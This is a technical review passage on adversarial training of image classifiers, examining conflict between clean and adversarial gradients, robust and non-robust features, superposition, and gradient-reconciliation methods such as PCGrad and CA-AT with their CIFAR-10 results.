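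Large networks may be able to fit both losses on their training images, in which case both gradients approach zero. Dong and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels, a budget of 8/255 and no explicit regularisation. Both PGD-based adversarial training and TRADES reached almost 100% accuracy on the training images, whether or not the images were perturbed by a 10-step attack. This suggests that the two losses don't have to remain in conflict for a network of this size, although accuracy near 100% doesn't guarantee a loss near zero.

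### Large budgets make the adversarial gradient unstable

Training may not reach a stationary point, though, because the adversarial gradient can change abruptly. A tiny change in the weights usually changes the clean gradient only slightly, but it can move the worst perturbation to a different part of the permitted range. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, and Dong and colleagues prove versions of the same bound. If a perturbation within the budget changes the weight gradient by at most Kε, then for any two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂,

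‖g_a(θ₁) − g_a(θ₂)‖ ≤ ‖g_c(θ₁) − g_c(θ₂)‖ + 2Kε.

The extra 2Kε arises because the adversarial gradient can lie up to Kε from the clean one at each set of weights. The same assumption gives μ ≤ ½K²ε² without the first-order approximation. A larger budget therefore allows more disagreement between g_a and g_c, and between g_a before and after a small step.

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues give an example with a single weight θ, an input of 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). Near θ = 0, the clean gradient is 0.5. With a perturbation budget of ε, the worst input is 1 + ε if θ is slightly positive and 1 − ε if it is slightly negative, so the adversarial gradient jumps between (1 + ε)/2 and (1 − ε)/2. For ε = 0.6, these values are 0.8 and 0.2. For ε = 1.2, they are 1.1 and −0.1, so the two gradients conflict only when θ is slightly negative.

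Their experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fit this account. During the last 2,000 steps, the gradient was close to zero in standard training, but it stayed larger in adversarial training and grew with the perturbation budget. They also shifted the trained weights slightly in opposite directions and compared the perturbations PGD found. These were very similar when the shift was along a random direction, but much less alike when it was along the direction in which the loss curved most.

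When Dong and colleagues trained networks on random labels, PGD-based adversarial training failed to converge, while TRADES reached almost 100% training accuracy. The adversarial gradients for the same images were also less similar from one epoch to the next in PGD-based training than in TRADES. PGD-based training did converge when they started with the clean loss alone and gradually shifted the weight to the adversarial loss. So adding the clean gradient can help a network learn to fit adversarial examples, at least early in training and in this extreme case.

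Liu, Salzmann and colleagues tried raising the budget gradually instead. For a VGG network on CIFAR-10, a linear increase reduced the clean error from 28.25% to 23.56%, while the error under a 10-step PGD attack barely changed, from 56.22% to 56.09%. For a ResNet-18, the error under attack fell from 55.00% to 53.46%, and the clean error barely changed, from 18.62% to 18.55%. The final budget was the same, so the VGG result shows that some of the lost clean accuracy can come from how training proceeds. Neither experiment measured the angle between g_c and g_a, so they don't show whether less conflict caused the improvements.

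### A trade-off without conflict

Clean accuracy on new images can fall even if the gradients never conflict during training. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues demonstrate this kind of decline in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), using a linear regression model, which predicts a number, and training data without noise.

In a numerical version of their example, the true rule is y = 2x₁ + 2x₃, and the only clean training input is (0, 0, 1), with a target of 2. Many sets of weights fit this input, and gradient descent started from zero finds the smallest, (0, 0, 2). If we add an altered input, (1, 1, 0), whose correct target is also 2, the smallest weights that fit both inputs are (1, 1, 2). The first weight is now closer to its true value of 2, but the second has moved away from its true value of 0.

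Suppose the entries of the test inputs are uncorrelated, with a mean square of 1 for the first and 10 for the second. The expected squared error on clean test inputs then rises from 4 to 11. If both mean squares were 1, it would fall from 4 to 2. The damage therefore depends on whether the extra data shift the error towards a direction in which the test inputs have a larger mean square.

The two gradients never conflicted during training. The gradient of the squared error on one input is always a multiple of that input, and the two inputs are orthogonal, so the gradients' inner product is zero at every step. The model also fits both inputs perfectly, which brings both gradients to zero. The altered input is fixed here, and an attack on a deep network would behave differently, but the example shows that a trade-off doesn't require gradient conflict.

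This explanation implies that the drop in clean accuracy should shrink with more training data. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and standard training did narrow as the training set grew. They also tested robust self-training, in which a standard network labels extra images and a second network trains for robustness on both the original and extra images. They proved that this removes the trade-off in noiseless linear regression. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 extra images, it raised the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 87.3% to 91.8%, and its accuracy under a 20-step attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. However, standard self-training with the same extra images reached 96.4% clean accuracy, so a gap of 4.6 points remained.

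Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, asked whether the data make a trade-off unavoidable. They found that the smallest ℓ∞ distance in CIFAR-10 between a test image and a training image of a different class is 0.220. Since this is more than twice the usual budget of 0.031, attacks within that budget can't move two such images to the same point.

They then prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart and the perturbation budget is r. The classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. A clean input has distance zero from its own class and is at least 2r from every other. A perturbation of size r leaves it at most r from its own class and at least r from the others. But this classifier requires knowledge of every possible image in each class, and the distances between images in a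 dataset can't guarantee that the classes are separated beyond that dataset. The proof also doesn't show that a network can learn to be both accurate and robust from 50,000 images.

*Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) gives a reason why learning a classifier that is both accurate and robust may be hard. Any line that separates two classes is perfectly accurate, but if the gap between the classes is only just wide enough for a linear classifier to be robust, only one of those lines may be perfectly robust. Finding that line requires training examples close to the edges of the classes.

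Results from Yang and colleagues on deep networks also suggest that the difficulty lies largely in generalisation.

| Data and training | Clean accuracy, training images | Clean accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 100.00% | 93.81% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 99.84% | 83.51% |
| Restricted ImageNet, standard | 97.72% | 93.47% |
| Restricted ImageNet, adversarial | 96.22% | 90.33% |

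On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 10.30 points on test images but only 0.16 points on training images. The network still fit the clean training images, so gradient conflict can't explain this gap by preventing that fit, though it might have steered training towards weights that generalise worse. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs from a subset of ImageNet's classes, the drops were 3.14 points on test images and 1.50 on training images, so a failure to fit the clean images may matter more there.

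Yang and colleagues also added dropout to improve generalisation. On CIFAR-10, this raised the adversarially trained network's clean test accuracy to 85.20%, while its accuracy under attack fell slightly, from 43.51% to 43.07%. For one version of TRADES, clean accuracy rose from 85.55% to 86.43% and accuracy under attack rose from 46.63% to 49.01%. These gains recover only a small part of the lost clean accuracy.

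More recent explanations concern the shape of the decision boundary. In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted constant-valued pixels into CIFAR-10 images, which raised the clean accuracy of a standard network from 90.47% to 95.63%. Attacks on this network acted mostly through the inserted pixels, and Bai and colleagues conclude that the network gained accuracy by making its loss change very steeply with their values. This is weak evidence for a trade-off, because the original network had only 0.07% accuracy under PGD, so it had almost no robustness to lose.

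Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned but Boundary Says Sorry*, argue that adversarial training learns some difficult examples too thoroughly. They find that a trained network already largely ignores the perturbations on examples that still fool it, more than it does on examples it classifies correctly. In their view, the network treats these perturbations as noise when it could use them to place its decision boundary better.

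In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea by changing the attack for only some training images. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and identified "boundary" images, which the network classified correctly but could be made to misclassify by an attack of only 0.8/255. Reducing the perturbations on these images to 0.8/255 or zero barely affected robustness, and a suitable perturbation size improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations on the remaining images greatly weakened robustness.

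Wang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to a mismatch between changes in the input and changes in the network's internal representation. The experiment doesn't test this directly, and gradient conflict concentrated in the boundary images could also explain the result. If full-strength attacks on those images produce adversarial gradients that oppose the clean gradient and add little robustness, weakening the attacks would produce the same result. Measuring g_c and g_a separately for boundary and non-boundary images would test this explanation.

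## What does the alignment reveal about the features a network learns?

A network's features are the patterns in an input that it uses to decide on a class. The gradients g_c and g_a might point in different directions because different features help reduce the clean and adversarial losses. If so, the angle between the gradients would be evidence about what the network is learning.

### Robust and non-robust features

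*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial task to distinguish two kinds of feature. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95, say, and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each random with mean ηy and variance 1. If η is small, a single weak feature is little better than a guess. But averaging all of them cancels most of the noise, and the average gives the right label more than 99% of the time once η is at least 3/√d. With 10,000 weak features, an η of 0.03 is enough.

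An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, here 0.06, can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The average of the weak features then gives the wrong label more than 99% of the time, while the strong feature barely changes. Tsipras and colleagues therefore call the strong feature robust and the weak ones non-robust. They prove that on this task, a classifier with clean error rate r has robust accuracy of at most 19r. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both. More training data would not remove this tradeoff, unlike in the linear regression example of Raghunathan and colleagues.

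Linear classifiers for MNIST behaved similarly. Standard training, unlike adversarial training, gave weight even to features that were only weakly correlated with the label. Tsipras and colleagues also got a robust classifier from standard training by using only the more strongly correlated features.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave general definitions. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. For labels of +1 and −1:

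- f is useful if the average of y f(x) is positive;
- f is robustly useful if the average of y f(x + δ) is still positive when an attacker picks the worst permitted δ for each input;
- f is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition and fails the second.

The same feature can be robust under a small budget and non-robust under a larger one.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain useful non-robust features. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked a random target class, perturbed the image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to that class, and changed its label to match. The resulting dataset looks mislabelled to a person. A new network trained only on these images still reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary test images, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data.

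Some of that 63.3% accuracy might come from robust features, if the perturbations shifted them slightly towards the target class. In a second version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose the target according to the original class, so that the robust features consistently matched the wrong label. Learning those features would lower accuracy on ordinary images, but the network still reached 43.7%, far above the 10% expected from guessing. Networks can therefore learn to classify real photographs from patterns that a small perturbation can change.

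Some attacks may work without changing such patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for adversarial examples that exploit blind spots in one set of weights without using non-robust features directly. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that such examples exist. On these images, g_a might differ from g_c even if both losses reward the same features.

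### A worked example

A constructed example shows how the two kinds of feature could affect the angle. The classifier is linear, with positive weights and no bias term. An input with the label +1 has one strong feature with the value 1 and n weak features with the value 0.1 each, and the signs are reversed for the label −1. An attack can change each feature by at most 0.3, so the worst attack on a +1 input lowers the strong feature to 0.7 and the weak ones to −0.2.

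For a linear classifier, the descent direction is the input times its label, scaled by a positive factor that doesn't affect the cosine. Descent on the clean example therefore moves the weights along (1, 0.1, 0.1, ...), and descent on the adversarial example moves them along (0.7, −0.2, −0.2, ...).

| Weak features (n) | Inner product of the two directions | Cosine | Sign-conflict share |
|---|---|---|---|
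| 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 91% |
| 35 | 0 | 0 | 97% |
| 100 | −1.3 | −0.43 | 99% |

Both losses favour a larger weight on the strong feature. They compete over the weak features, whose weights the clean loss raises and the adversarial loss lowers. The strong feature adds 0.7 to the inner product and each weak one subtracts 0.02, so it takes 35 weak features to bring the cosine to zero. (The earlier result that a linear classifier's gradients can't conflict on a single image assumed non-negative pixel values, while the attack here makes some features negative.)

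The cosine is zero in this example because the two gradients' agreement on the strong feature's weight (cosine 1) cancels their opposition on the weak features' weights (cosine −1). The gradients have opposite signs on 97% of the weights, whereas independent gradients would have opposite signs on about half. In a deep network, each feature depends on many weights, so we can't split the gradient this neatly, but separate cosines for each layer might still reveal some of the cancellation.

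The outcome also depends on the perturbation budget. At a budget of 0.2, the cosine between the clean and adversarial gradients reaches zero with 80 weak features. At 0.05, the weak features keep their signs under attack and the gradients never conflict.

If we train this classifier on the adversarial loss alone, the weak features' weights fall to zero. If one becomes negative, the attacker raises that feature instead of lowering it, and the adversarial gradient pushes the weight back up. The weights therefore hover around zero, and the adversarial direction averaged over many steps is (0.7, 0, 0, ...). For n = 100, its cosine with the clean direction is 0.71, up from −0.43 at the start. The conflict has disappeared because the classifier has stopped using the weak features, although using them again would still lower the clean loss. High alignment late in training could therefore mean that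 a network has already given up clean accuracy for robustness.

### Feature purification

Unlike a linear classifier, a deep network has to learn its features. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) analysed how a two-layer ReLU network does this on artificial data. Each input is x = Mz + noise, where the columns of M are d orthogonal patterns and the entries of z give the amount of each pattern. Only about k entries of z are non-zero, with k much smaller than d. The label is the sign of ⟨w*, z⟩, a weighted sum of the entries in which all the weights have similar sizes.

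They prove that after standard training, many neurons have weights of roughly the form

one pattern + (k/d) × (a weighted sum of all the other patterns).

Allen-Zhu and Li call the second part a "dense mixture". If d = 10,000 and k = 27, and we ignore constants, each of the other patterns has a coefficient of about 0.003. An ordinary input contains only 27 patterns, with varying signs, so the mixture changes the neuron's response by about 0.003. A perturbation a tenth as long as the input, spread over all 10,000 patterns with matching signs, changes it by about 0.03.

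The mixture therefore has little effect on clean accuracy but makes the network easy to attack. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that under standard training, clean error approaches zero as d grows while robust error approaches 100%, even with unlimited training data. They also prove that if adversarial training then starts from this network, robust error approaches zero too. The weights change by only a vanishing fraction of their total squared length. They conclude that adversarial training mostly purifies features that the network has already learned.

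In their proof, each clean descent step moves every neuron slightly towards Mw*, the sum of all the patterns weighted by w*, because this direction is correlated with the label by construction. Over many steps, this builds up a dense mixture of the patterns in each neuron. Adversarial training has to remove most of the mixture's effect to make the network robust, so its updates must on balance move against the mixture.

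This resembles the worked example, where the single pattern corresponds to the strong feature and the dense mixture to the weak ones. But the theorems don't give the sign of ⟨g_c, g_a⟩, which also depends on how closely the gradients align on everything else. Allen-Zhu and Li report cosines for AlexNet and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, but these compare each neuron's weights before and after adversarial training. A high value, such as 0.8, means the neuron changed little. The clean and adversarial gradients could still oppose each other over the small part that did change.

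### Learning non-robust features first

Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, studied data constructed with separate robust and non-robust features. Each input consists of patches. A few contain the robust feature of the input's class, such as a cat's ears in a photograph, at a high strength α. The many remaining patches contain the class's non-robust feature at a low strength β, about the same as the noise. The perturbation budget ε is roughly as large as β and much smaller than α.

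For a two-layer convolutional network, they prove that standard training mainly learns the non-robust features, which gives good clean accuracy and almost no robustness. Adversarial training learns the robust features and gives good robust accuracy. The proof follows how fast the network's weight on each feature grows. Early in adversarial training, and for a given current weight, this growth is proportional to

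(number of patches with the feature) × (strength)³ × (1 − share removed by the attack)³.

The cube comes from the network's activation function, a smoothed ReLU. In the simulation, each input had one robust patch with α = 2 and fifteen non-robust patches with β = 1. Before the attack has much effect, the growth factors are 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one, so the non-robust feature grows faster. As the network comes to rely on the non-robust feature, the attack removes more of it, and its growth factor falls to zero. With the simulation's budget of 1.2, the attack can remove at most 60% of the robust feature, so that feature's growth factor never falls below 8 × 0.4³, or about 0.5. The robust feature eventually overtakes the non-robust one. Clean test accuracy became perfect while robust accuracy was still zero. Robust accuracy started to rise only after about 150 of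 the 1,000 epochs.

Here the adversarial update to the non-robust feature stops, rather than reversing as it did in the linear example. If g_c still strengthens the non-robust feature while g_a leaves it unchanged, the cosine falls but the inner product can stay positive. The activation function may explain the difference from the linear example. A neuron's gradient is zero once an attack pushes its input below zero, whereas a linear classifier has no such cutoff.

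The type of attack may also matter. The attack in the proof lowers only the correct class's score. If an attack also inserted another class's non-robust feature, training on the attacked images would push the network's weight on that feature down, while training on clean images of that other class would push it up. The clean and adversarial gradients could then conflict when averaged over a batch. Li and Li's theorems and experiments address the features that the network learns, not the angle between the gradients.

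They also tested their account on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Following Ilyas and colleagues, they reconstructed each image to match its internal representation in either a standard network or an adversarially trained one. They treated the reconstructions from the standard network as containing non-robust features and those from the adversarially trained network as containing robust ones. During standard training, networks became more accurate on the non-robust set than on the robust set, and adversarial training shifted learning towards the robust set. This supports the theory, but the test is partly circular because it uses a standard network to define non-robust features, and we would expect another standard network to do well on images built from those features.

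### Features shared between classes

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, argue that the adversarial loss can discourage even robust features when several classes share them, as cars and trucks share wheels. Wheels help a network distinguish a car from a frog, but they also raise the score for "truck", which the loss penalises when the image shows a car.

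"Class attribution similarity" measures how much a network uses features that classes share. Each feature in the last hidden layer is multiplied by its weight for the image's class, and the resulting vectors are averaged over the attacked test images of each class. The measure is the sum of the positive cosines between each class's average vector and every other class's, which can be at most 90 for ten classes. The values below are from adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy in brackets.

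| Point in training | Budget 8/255 | Budget 12/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 (36.9%) | 15.6 (29.8%) | 14.4 (23.8%) |
| Most robust epoch | 25.6 (47.8%) | 18.9 (38.7%) | 17.5 (31.3%) |
| Last epoch | 9.0 (42.5%) | 8.7 (34.1%) | 8.4 (28.1%) |

Similarity and robust accuracy rose and then fell together. The fall in robust accuracy is robust overfitting, in which a network keeps improving on attacked training images while getting worse on attacked test images. Training with single-step attacks can also fail abruptly. In one such run, similarity fell to 2.1 as robust accuracy dropped to nearly zero.

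Wei and colleagues explain this with a model of three classes, in which each class has its own feature and shares a different one with each of the other two. They prove that above a certain budget, adversarial training gives the shared features no weight, even though increasing that weight, up to the weight on the class-specific features, would always make a correct answer under attack more likely. The proof uses a simplified loss in place of cross-entropy, so it illustrates how training could discard useful features but doesn't establish that this happens in image networks. The table doesn't establish that losing shared features causes overfitting, since it could instead be a consequence of overfitting. Training with softer labels, which give some probability to related classes, preserved both the similarity and the robustness. This fits their explanation, but softer labels also change other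 things about training.

Wei and colleagues didn't measure the alignment of g_c and g_a in these experiments, but their account suggests that high alignment could sometimes be misleading. The clean loss also rises when a car image gets a higher "truck" score. Late in training, both gradients might therefore push the network to drop the same robust feature, and alignment would be high while robust accuracy on test images fell.

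### Superposition

A network may also be vulnerable because of how it stores its features. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions can't then all be orthogonal, so activating one feature also activates others slightly. This interference does little harm when few features are active, but an attacker can slightly activate many features at once so that their effects add up.

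*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that the vulnerability of small artificial networks closely followed the number of features they stored per dimension. Its claims about how much this explains in practice were cautious. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism more directly in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained small classifiers with a narrow middle layer and calculated which perturbation would best exploit the interference between features. PGD's perturbations had average cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with about zero for random perturbations. These cosines compare changes to the input, so they don't measure alignment between g_c and g_a. Stevinson and colleagues also found that networks can be vulnerable without superposition.

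If superposition makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training might reduce it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that it did so in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. For ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, they had to measure superposition indirectly, by how well a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct a layer's activity using a few active features at a time. Reconstruction was better for more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as evidence of less superposition. They know of no other explanation, but one plausible possibility is that a robust network may discard fine detail from its images, which could make its activity simpler and easier to reconstruct.

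In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by removing non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. He used the same kind of toy network, with 30 robust features scaled up by a factor of 6 and 70 non-robust features scaled down to 0.2. At all four sparsity levels tested, training on an equal mix of clean and adversarial loss dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. Standard training dropped none at the two highest sparsity levels.

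The set-up makes this result almost inevitable. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 1 for these data, while non-robust features could not exceed 0.2. The attacker could therefore overwhelm any of these features, and the network lost very little on clean inputs by ignoring them. The experiment confirms that a mixed loss can remove features that only the clean loss rewards, as in the worked example, but Elimadi didn't test whether this explains the results for real networks.

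Bereska and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that adversarial training can also increase the number of features in a network, so we can't infer from a network's robustness that it has dropped features.

Superposition could affect alignment even if the data contained no non-robust features. When two features share weights, a step that protects one from interference can weaken the other, so g_c and g_a might conflict because of how the network stores its features. Widening the layer should reduce this kind of conflict, but it would not remove conflict caused by non-robust features in the data.

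### What each level of alignment can mean

Several explanations fit any given cosine, and the support for them varies.

| Alignment | Possible explanation | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | The losses compete over non-robust features | Calculated in the worked example; inferred for deep networks |
| Negative | The losses favour the same feature but disagree about its weight | Calculated for the one-weight classifier in the previous section |
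| Negative | Training on the mixed loss has reached a compromise | Follows mathematically for gradients over the full training set |
| Near zero | Agreement on some features cancels opposition on others | Calculated in the worked example; inferred for deep networks |
| Near zero | Noise or overfitting has lowered the cosine | Fort and colleagues measured the effect of overfitting between clean images; inferred for g_c and g_a |
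| High | Both losses reward the same robust features | Calculated in the worked example with no weak features; inferred for deep networks |
| High | The network has already dropped its non-robust features | Calculated in the worked example; inferred for deep networks |
| High | The attack is weak, or gradient masking has defeated it | Certain for a budget of zero; otherwise needs a stronger attack to check |

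Conflict between the clean and adversarial gradients does not prove that a network has learned non-robust features. The one-weight classifier had such conflict, even though its only feature kept its sign under attack and was therefore robust.

The experiments on trained networks provide direct evidence about features. Ilyas and colleagues showed that non-robust features can support accurate classification, and Wei and colleagues measured how the use of shared features changes during training. Connecting these findings to alignment would require measuring the features and both gradients in the same network at the same point in training. One way to do this is with the reconstructed images that Li and Li used. If competition over non-robust features causes the conflict, g_a should have a positive inner product with the gradient computed on the robust reconstructions and a negative one with the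 gradient computed on the non-robust reconstructions.

Even if high alignment persists under a stronger attack, the clean and adversarial losses may never have competed, or the network may have already stopped using the features that made them compete. Measuring alignment earlier in training can help distinguish these cases, since only the second requires a period of lower alignment.

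## Does reconciling the two gradients make a model both accurate and robust?

If conflict between the clean and adversarial gradients reduces accuracy, changing the update to remove the conflict should recover some of that accuracy. Methods for this come from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once and a step that improves one task may harm another.

### Gradient surgery

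One such method is PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", which Yu, Kumar and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020). If the inner product of two gradients is zero or positive, PCGrad leaves them alone. If it is negative, PCGrad removes from each gradient the component that opposes the other. For the clean and adversarial gradients, this gives

g_c′ = g_c − (⟨g_c, g_a⟩ / ‖g_a‖²) g_a

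g_a′ = g_a − (⟨g_c, g_a⟩ / ‖g_c‖²) g_c,

and the update follows the sum of the two. Since g_a′ is orthogonal to g_c, and g_c′ never has a negative inner product with g_c, a small step cannot raise the clean loss. The same holds for the adversarial loss.

For the earlier pair g_c = (1, 0) and g_a = (−0.5, 1), PCGrad's projected gradients are (0.8, 0.4) and (0, 1), which average to (0.4, 0.7). A step of size 0.1 along this average lowers the clean loss by 0.04 and the adversarial loss by 0.05, compared with 0.025 and 0.0375 for the plain average. But the new update is also 44% longer. When it is shortened to the length of the plain average, the reductions become 0.028 and 0.035, so the clean loss falls slightly more than under the plain average and the adversarial loss slightly less. With only two gradients, PCGrad amounts to reweighting them and taking a longer step. In this example, the projected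 gradients sum to 1.5g_c + 1.4g_a.

Reweighting can't remove a trade-off that is already in the losses. In the one-weight classifier described earlier, the adversarial loss is lowest at a weight of 0.75 and the clean loss at 1.10. Where PCGrad stops depends on where it starts. If we start from zero and take small steps, the weight rises to 0.75 and stops there, because between 0.75 and 1.10 the gradients are directly opposed and both projections are zero. If we start from a large weight, it stops at 1.10. Training on an equal mix of the losses reaches 0.93 from either side.

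Yu and colleagues prove a similar result for two convex losses. With small enough steps, PCGrad ends either at the minimum of the summed loss or at a point where the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. They expect noise in mini-batch gradients to prevent the second outcome in practice.

They also state that conflicting gradients are not harmful on their own, since the average gradient is still the right direction for lowering the average loss. In their account, conflict is harmful when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss curves sharply. The longer gradient then dominates the update, and because of the curvature, the step helps the dominant task less and harms the other more than would be expected from the gradients.

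Their theorem on when PCGrad beats the plain sum after one step reflects this. It requires high curvature, a large enough step, and a cosine of at most −2‖g_1‖‖g_2‖/(‖g_1‖² + ‖g_2‖²). If the gradients have equal length, only a cosine of −1 meets this last condition. If one is ten times longer than the other, a cosine of −0.2 is enough. Adversarial training may well satisfy all three conditions in its later stages, when g_c has shrunk, but measuring the angle alone can't establish that.

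Later work questions whether removing the opposing component is always right. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad works well only if it handles the tasks in random order, which would be odd if the removed components were simply harmful. *Task Weighting through Gradient Projection for Multitask Learning* (2024) explains that another method, Gradient Vaccine, modifies gradients even when their cosine is already positive. The best-developed method for reconciling clean and adversarial gradients also modifies them in that case.

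### Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training

Xue and colleagues presented their method, Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training (CA-AT), at the British Machine Vision Conference in 2025. It replaces the fixed weight λ of the mixed loss with a target cosine γ, usually 0.8 or 0.9. For each batch, CA-AT works as follows:

1. Run PGD and compute g_c and g_a separately.
2. Compute their cosine, φ.
3. If φ is at most γ, add enough of the clean gradient to g_a to make the update's cosine with g_c equal to γ.
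4. If φ is greater than γ, discard g_a and use g_c alone.

The update in the third step is g_a + kg_c, where

k = (‖g_a‖/‖g_c‖) × ( γ√(1−φ²)/√(1−γ²) − φ ).

We can check that this gives the intended angle by splitting g_a into a part parallel to g_c, with signed length φ‖g_a‖ (negative if the two gradients conflict), and a part perpendicular to it, with length √(1−φ²)‖g_a‖. Adding kg_c leaves the perpendicular part unchanged and brings the parallel part to √(1−φ²)‖g_a‖ × γ/√(1−γ²). The ratio of the parallel part to the perpendicular part is then γ/√(1−γ²), so the new vector has a cosine of γ with g_c.

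The gradients (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1) have a cosine of −0.45. With γ = 0.8, k is 1.83 and the update is (1.33, 1). A step of size 0.1 lowers the clean loss by 0.133 and the adversarial loss by only 0.033, whereas PCGrad's update lowered the two by similar amounts.

CA-AT protects only the clean loss. When the cosine φ is below −√(1−γ²), the angle between CA-AT's update and the adversarial gradient g_a exceeds 90 degrees, so the step raises the adversarial loss. This threshold is −0.6 for γ = 0.8 and about −0.44 for γ = 0.9. Xue and colleagues say they prioritize clean accuracy.

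The update also changes abruptly at γ. When φ is just below γ, k is close to zero and the update is almost exactly g_a, but once φ is just above γ, the update is g_c. At a high cosine, a clean step also lowers the adversarial loss, but it may do so by much less than an adversarial step. If g_c is a tenth as long as g_a and their cosine is 0.9, the clean step achieves only 9% of the adversarial step's improvement in adversarial loss.

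A high target cosine gives CA-AT a practical advantage over PCGrad. When shared noise masks a conflict between the full-data gradients, PCGrad leaves the batch gradients unchanged, but CA-AT can still adjust them. For the same reason, an adjustment by CA-AT is not evidence that the gradients conflict in the strict sense.

### Lower conflict and higher accuracy

Xue and colleagues tracked the conflict product μ while training ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. μ was consistently lower with CA-AT (γ = 0.8 or 0.9) than with an equal mix of losses (λ = 0.5) or the adversarial loss alone (λ = 1). They report these results only as curves. On CIFAR-10 they repeated the comparison with three other attacks during training, including a targeted one, which tries to make the model assign an image to a particular wrong class, and μ was again lower with CA-AT. In one run with γ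 = 0.9, μ fluctuated between epochs 60 and 90, which they attribute to a high learning rate in that period.

CA-AT changes the update, not g_c or g_a, so a lower μ means training has reached weights where the gradients are better aligned or just smaller in norm.

The accuracies are more striking. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 for training and testing.

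| Test | CA-AT, γ = 0.8 | Equal mix, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 86.59% | 82.39% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 76.49% | 51.90% |
| PGD | 74.42% | 47.03% |
| AutoPGD | 63.01% | 39.96% |
| FAB | 81.77% | 80.90% |
| Targeted FAB | 68.61% | 65.38% |

AutoPGD is AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD. In these figures, CA-AT raises clean accuracy by 4.20 points and accuracy under PGD by 27.39 points. On a ResNet-34, clean accuracy rose from 83.05% to 87.53%, and accuracy under PGD rose from 59.73% to 80.98%.

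Part of the difference might come from step length and loss weighting rather than conflict. Xue and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods, but CA-AT takes longer steps. For orthogonal gradients of equal length, its update at γ = 0.8 is 2.4 times as long as the equal mix. CA-AT also weights the losses differently. If g_a is five times as long as g_c and their cosine is 0.5, then k is 3.3, which corresponds to a mixed loss with 77% of the weight on clean images. Xue and colleagues partly address the weighting by also plotting results for λ between 0 and 1, where most CA-AT networks did better on both clean and robust accuracy. They did not match update lengths.

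The method also improved accuracy on both clean and adversarial examples when Xue and colleagues fine-tuned image transformers that had been adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet. They trained only small added modules called adapters. The gains were largest on two datasets with fine-grained categories, one of bird species and one of dog breeds. They leave open whether language models show a similar conflict in adversarial training.

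### What stronger attacks find

The large gain in robustness depends on the attack. The appendix to the 2024 version of the paper gives AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10 for CA-AT, though not for the equal mix.

| CA-AT network (ResNet-18) | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 86.59% | 90.09% |
| PGD | 74.42% | 70.21% |
| AutoPGD | 63.01% | 66.24% |
| Targeted AutoPGD with a different loss | 40.04% | 28.44% |
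| AutoAttack | 35.17% | 24.72% |

At γ = 0.8, the model's accuracy under AutoAttack is less than half its accuracy under PGD, a gap of 39 points. For the conventional network that Ye and colleagues tested, the gap was about 4 points. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* treats a very large gap between accuracy under the fast gradient sign method and accuracy under AutoAttack as a sign of gradient masking. At γ = 0.8, that gap is 41 points.

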